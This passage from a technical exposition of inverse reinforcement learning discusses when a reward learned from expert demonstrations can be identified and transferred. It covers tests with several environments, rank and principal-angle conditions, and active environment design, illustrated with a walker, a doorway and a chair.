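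In the first environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the agent does. The expert therefore chooses its actions at random. An agent trained on the reversed reward does the same, so the reversed reward explains the expert's behavior perfectly.

In the second environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.25, except that choosing a in state 0 raises the probability to 0.25 + δ. If δ is 0.01, the expert chooses a in state 0 about 49.8 per cent of the time, and an agent with the reversed reward would choose it about 50.2 per cent of the time. An observer would need about 50,000 recorded choices for that gap to reach two standard errors. A retrained agent would lose only about 0.0001 of the true return, so the reward would pass again.

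In the third environment, action a keeps the agent in state 0, and action b takes it to state 1, which it can never leave. An agent trained on the reversed reward stays in state 0 about 96 per cent of the time at each step. It loses 4.81 on average, out of a possible 16.2. (The paper's formula for this environment has the wrong state number. As printed, the loss would be about 1.14.)

The reversed reward contains no leaked value, but a reward that does can pass in the same way. The first two environments give the agent almost no influence over where it goes, so hardly any state-only reward could fail there. Similarly, the moving floor in the corridor carries the walker past the doorway whatever the bonus is.

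An experimenter can check for this by deliberately adding a leak, in the form of a doorway bonus, to the true reward, training an agent on the result, and running the same test. If that agent also passes, the environment can't expose a leak of that size, and the recovered reward's pass is only weak evidence that it has no such leak. Gleave and colleagues' hand-built Mirage reward could similarly be used to check whether the test detects errors in rarely visited places.

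### Watching the expert in a second house

An experimenter can record the same expert in several environments before inferring the reward, instead of testing a finished reward in more environments. Something that serves as a means in one environment may be useless in another, where the expert's behaviour will show whether it wants that thing for its own sake. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proposed letting the learner choose these environments. If the learner can choose any environment, a small number is enough to remove the ambiguity that comes from observing the expert in too few. If the choice is restricted, repeatedly picking the most informative environment comes close to the best result possible with the same number of environments.

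Suppose a builder takes down the wall in the two-room house but leaves the door frame standing. The walker now has two ten-step routes to the chair, one through the frame and one beside it. Under the true reward both are worth 0.35. A bonus of 0.05 in the frame, which the walker reaches after seven steps, adds about 0.024 to the first route. A perfect expert with that reward would always go through the frame. An expert who wants only the chair has no reason to prefer either route, and a single walk beside the frame rules out a positive bonus of any size. (If the expert does value the frame, it will go through every time, and the bonus is correct.)

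The frame needs to stay, because a house with no doorway to avoid couldn't rule out a bonus for standing in any doorway.

This house is useful for inference, but a retraining test that measures only scores can't detect the leak there, because an agent trained on the leaky reward goes through the frame, reaches the chair in ten steps and loses no true reward.

### When two environments are enough

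If an expert varies its actions as the maximum causal entropy model predicts, observing it in one environment narrows its reward to a family of candidates. These differ from the true reward by v(s) − γE[v(s′)], where v can be any function of the state and the expectation uses that environment's dynamics. A second environment gives another family, and a reward that explains the expert in both environments must belong to both families. Cao and colleagues call two environments value-distinguishing if the families overlap only in rewards that differ from the true one by a constant. Observing the expert in both environments then determines the reward up to that constant.

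Two versions of the corridor make a pair that we can check by hand. Each has a start, a doorway and a goal, and the walker can step forward or stand still. In one version, the moving floor carries the walker forward whichever it chooses. In the other, the floor is ordinary.

Neither floor is enough alone, because the moving floor allows any doorway bonus and the ordinary floor allows an advantage stored by action. If a reward explains the expert on both floors, its error can't depend on the action, because both actions lead to the same place on the moving floor. The errors for standing still and stepping forward must therefore be equal on the ordinary floor too. That requires v to have the same value on each tile as on the next, so v is constant along the corridor, which makes the error constant and the doorway bonus zero.

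Larger environments need a computer. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the definition into a condition that is easy to check. For each action a, write Tₐ for the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state. Place the matrices for the two environments side by side and stack the results for all the actions. The reward is determined up to a constant if and only if

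rank [ I − γ₁T¹ₐ , I − γ₂T²ₐ ] = 2|S| − 1,

where |S| is the number of states. The rank is the number of independent columns. For two houses with 50 tiles and five actions, the matrix has 250 rows and 100 columns, and its rank must be 99. The missing one corresponds to the constant that no behaviour can reveal.

The two environments can be the same house if the experts have different discount factors. Rolland and colleagues show that this works under the same condition that lets a single expert reveal a state-only reward. The two-room house meets this condition because the walker can stand still anywhere and reach every tile. The experimenter must know both discount factors and be sure that both experts optimize the same reward.

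In practice, small errors in the estimated dynamics can change whether the rank condition appears to hold. If an experimenter estimates the dynamics of one house twice from separate samples, chance differences can make the two estimates look like a value-distinguishing pair. A related problem arises in Example 3.3, the reversed reward, where the first two environments satisfy the condition for every δ above zero. Perfect knowledge of the expert's behaviour would therefore rule out the reversed reward, but realistic amounts of data do not.

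### How different do the environments have to be?

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no condition with a measure based on angles. The changes of reward that can't be detected in one environment form a flat space, like a sheet of paper, and each environment has its own sheet. Any two sheets share the constant changes, as two crossing sheets of paper share a line. If they cross at a wide angle, an observer who knows roughly where the true reward lies relative to each sheet can locate it well, but if they are nearly parallel, a small error can move the estimate a long way along them.

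Principal angles extend this idea to spaces with many dimensions. The first is the angle between the closest pair of directions, one from each space. The second is the angle between the closest pair at right angles to those, and so on. The first angle between two environments is always zero because their spaces share the constants. The second, θ₂, is above zero exactly when the rank condition holds. In Example 3.3, θ₂ shrinks towards zero with δ.

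Their Theorem 3.10 covers two experts with the same true reward in different environments. Suppose that each expert's behaviour falls short of the best possible under the recovered reward by at most ε̂. An agent trained on that reward in any environment with the same states and actions then loses at most

ε̂ / [ησ sin²(θ₂/2)].

The constants η and σ depend on the task and on how the expert varies its actions. When the angle is small, halving it makes the bound about four times larger.

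Theorem 3.11 covers one expert and a new environment close to the original. The loss is at most

(2/η) · max{ 2ε̂/σ, D² sin²θ_max },

where θ_max is the largest principal angle between the old and new environments and D is the greatest distance between any two rewards the method considers. More demonstrations reduce the first term in the braces but not the second. This is the nearest thing to a guarantee that a reward which works in one place will work in similar places.

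These guarantees are numerically very weak. With the usual bonus for varied actions, the bound for two experts includes the factors |A|^(2+H) and exp(2RH/τ), where |A| is the number of actions, H is 1/(1 − γ), R is the largest reward and τ is the weight of the bonus. In a task like Example 3.3, with two actions, γ = 0.9 and R and τ both 1, those factors alone multiply ε̂ by about two trillion. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants are large and say they describe the worst case.

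"Close" is also a demanding requirement. Their general formula for estimating θ_max from the change in dynamics gives no useful limit for a 50-tile house if even one move leads somewhere new, because it allows the sine of the angle to be as high as about 40, and a sine can't exceed 1. An experimenter who knows both layouts should calculate the angle directly.

The angles predicted the pattern in a small experiment. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour recorded one expert in a grid with a north wind and another in the same grid with an east wind. They varied the wind's strength and gave the method between 1,000 and a million demonstrations from each expert. They then retrained agents on the recovered rewards in a grid with a south wind and in a windless grid where each action moved the agent in a different direction than in the training grids. With stronger winds, the two training grids differed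 more and the rewards transferred better to both new grids.

### Choosing where to watch next

Angles compare environments without using anything the method has already learned about the reward. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose each new environment in light of the demonstrations so far. Their method keeps a collection of candidate rewards R that fit the data, and picks the environment T that achieves

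max_T min_π E_R[ V*_T(R) − V_T^π(R) ].

The bracket is the loss from following policy π when R is the true reward. For each environment, the method finds the policy with the smallest average loss over the candidate rewards. It then records the expert in the environment where this smallest average loss is largest. If that largest value is zero, optimising the average of the candidate rewards gives optimal behaviour in every environment on the list, but not necessarily in others.

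One experiment tried this in a maze with three goals worth 1 each and patches of lava worth −1. The method could add or move obstacles, and it was given two of the expert's walks in each maze it chose. After three mazes it had located all three goals and most of the lava. When the maze never changed, the expert always went to the nearest goal, so the method could learn about only that one. Three randomly generated mazes also failed to reveal all the goals.

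For larger tasks, they adapted AIRL so that all environments share one state-only reward g(s), while each has its own shaping function h. This suits the search for leaks because the doorway's value changes with the floor plan. Each h can absorb the doorway's value in its own house, leaving g to represent what the expert wants in all of them.

They then ran a proper retraining test. They gave the method 50 demonstrations in total, then trained fresh agents on the finished reward in ten unseen environments per task. The maze had new walls, and the robot simulations had altered bodies and gravity. In the table, 0 is the score of random behaviour and 100 is the expert's.

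| Task | One environment | Several, chosen at random | Several, chosen by the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 52 | 53 | 71 |
| Hopper | 34 | 56 | 52 |
| HalfCheetah | 16 | 40 | 35 |
| Swimmer | 44 | 53 | 69 |

Using several environments helped with all three robots, but choosing them carefully helped only in the maze and with Swimmer. The differences between random and careful choice for Hopper and HalfCheetah are small enough to be due to chance. Even with the best rewards, the agents performed well below the expert, and for Swimmer, behaviour cloning scored 130 without learning a reward. In the maze, giving single-environment AIRL more demonstrations did not significantly improve it.

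### Measuring what an environment can reveal

In later work, Villin and colleagues choose environments by how much information they offer about the reward. For each environment, they calculate how strongly the best behaviour would respond to a small change in each part of the reward. A part that produces no response can't be learned there, however many demonstrations the expert gives. If H_P describes these responses in environment P and H_k is their total over the k environments already used, the potential gain from P is

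g_k(P) = max over v of (vᵀH_P v) / (vᵀH_k v),

where v is a change to the reward that at least one available environment can detect. The gain is large when P would reveal something about which the method has little information.

The responses depend on the unknown true reward, so the method first rotates through the environments to get a rough estimate. It then always chooses the environment with the largest estimated gain. Villin and colleagues prove that the worst loss across the available environments eventually falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. Adding environments lengthens the initial rotation but doesn't slow later improvement.

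In one experiment, they built sets of ten environments, each with 20 states and five actions. The environments in "uniform" sets all differed from one another to a similar degree, while "arbitrary" sets included some that were much more unusual than others. After 100 demonstrations, they computed the best policy for each recovered reward in 1,000 unseen environments and recorded the worst loss. The table gives losses multiplied by 100.

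| Source of the demonstrations | Uniform set | Arbitrary set |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Rotation first, then active choice | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues' rule | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Rotation throughout | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One fixed environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| One fixed environment, behaviour cloning | 15.05 | 20.01 |

In the uniform sets, nearly all the benefit came from using several environments, and their order hardly mattered. In the arbitrary sets, actively choosing environments cut the loss by about a third compared with rotating through them. In the last two rows, copying the expert's behaviour transferred better than a reward learned in a single environment, which goes against the usual argument for IRL.

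The version with the lowest losses skipped the initial rotation, so the proof does not cover it. Principal angles also do not explain why the arbitrary sets were harder. A larger angle should favour transfer, but the second angle between environments averaged 0.57 radians in the arbitrary sets and 0.03 in the uniform sets. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour had warned that their bound may be loose for more than two environments.

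### Putting the chair out of reach

Villin and colleagues also tested the method on sets of 100 small mazes, each with 49 cells and three goals. Choosing mazes actively from the start needed 20 demonstrations to match what rotation achieved with 100. The version that rotated first caught up with the fully active version after about 60 demonstrations.

Roughly a third of the mazes had no route to any goal, yet the active method often chose these. Such mazes can be informative because both studies assume an expert that chooses more evenly when its options are closer in value. When every goal is out of reach and the rest of the maze is open, this expert wanders at random, which shows that none of the cells it can reach is worth more than the others. Kleine Buening and colleagues had written that unsolvable mazes give no information, but that is wrong for this kind of expert.

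Walling off the chair while leaving the doorway open is about the most sensitive check possible for a doorway bonus. The smallest bonus that makes waiting in the doorway worthwhile is proportional to the reward for the chair, and it falls to zero when the chair is out of reach. An expert with any doorway bonus, however small, would then do best by going to the doorway and staying there. If the expert wanders past it instead, the doorway was only a means of reaching the chair.

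The same house can expose a leak in a finished reward, but only if the experimenter records where the agent goes. No agent can reach the chair, so every agent has a true reward of 0, and training on the leaky reward doesn't lower it. The only sign of the leak is the time the agent spends in the doorway.

A human expert probably wouldn't wander at random in a house where the chair is walled in. They might stop, or stand in the doorway waiting for someone to take the wall down. A method that assumes random wandering would then infer that they like the doorway, so the experiment would create the leak it was meant to remove.

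### Leaks that no available environment reveals

In practice an experimenter has a limited list of environments. Villin and colleagues' Theorem 3.7 bounds the loss in an environment P that isn't on the list by the sum of two terms. The first shrinks with more demonstrations. The second is proportional to g⊥(P)B², where B is an upper limit on the size of the reward and g⊥(P) measures how strongly the best behaviour in P depends on parts of the reward that no listed environment reveals. More demonstrations from the same list can't reduce the second term.

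For example, if every house on the list has the moving floor, a doorway bonus belongs to the second term. The expert passes through the doorway once per walk in every house, so a million walks provide no more information about the bonus than ten. Adding one house with an ordinary floor would make the bonus detectable.

An experimenter who knows the dynamics can work out which parts of the reward an environment can reveal before recording anyone, because this depends on the dynamics and the features the reward may use, not on what the expert wants. For example, the experimenter can check whether a doorway bonus would change behaviour in any of the test houses. If it wouldn't, a pass in those houses is no evidence against the bonus.

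Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of environments can fully determine the reward if, in all of them, some part of the state changes by itself, unaffected by the agent's actions or the rest of the state. Weather and stock prices are typical examples. In the house, it might be a gate in the doorway that opens and closes on a timer. An open gate is useful to the walker, so a recovered reward might give something for every step the gate is open. If each recording continues after the walker sits down, this extra reward changes none of the walker's choices, whatever the timer's settings. But in a house where a pedal holds the gate open, a new agent may stand on the pedal for ever.

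The experiments with active choice are also far simpler than most uses of IRL. Villin and colleagues used environments small enough to list every state, with a separate reward for each combination of state and action. Their theory also covers rewards that are a weighted sum of features, but the experimenter must know the right features in advance. Rolland and colleagues show that a short list of features can make the reward easier to determine. But if the list includes doorways and omits chairs, the method may have to attribute the walks to a reward for doorways, and choosing different houses won't correct that error.

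The main theory also assumes that the expert's reliability in picking the better action is known. Villin and colleagues show that a moderate error in this estimate adds a loss that grows with the square of the error and doesn't shrink with more demonstrations. Their extension to other expert mistakes requires that a single, slightly wrong reward explain the expert's behaviour in every environment. This may not hold for a person who knows one house well but wrongly believes that a door is locked in another.
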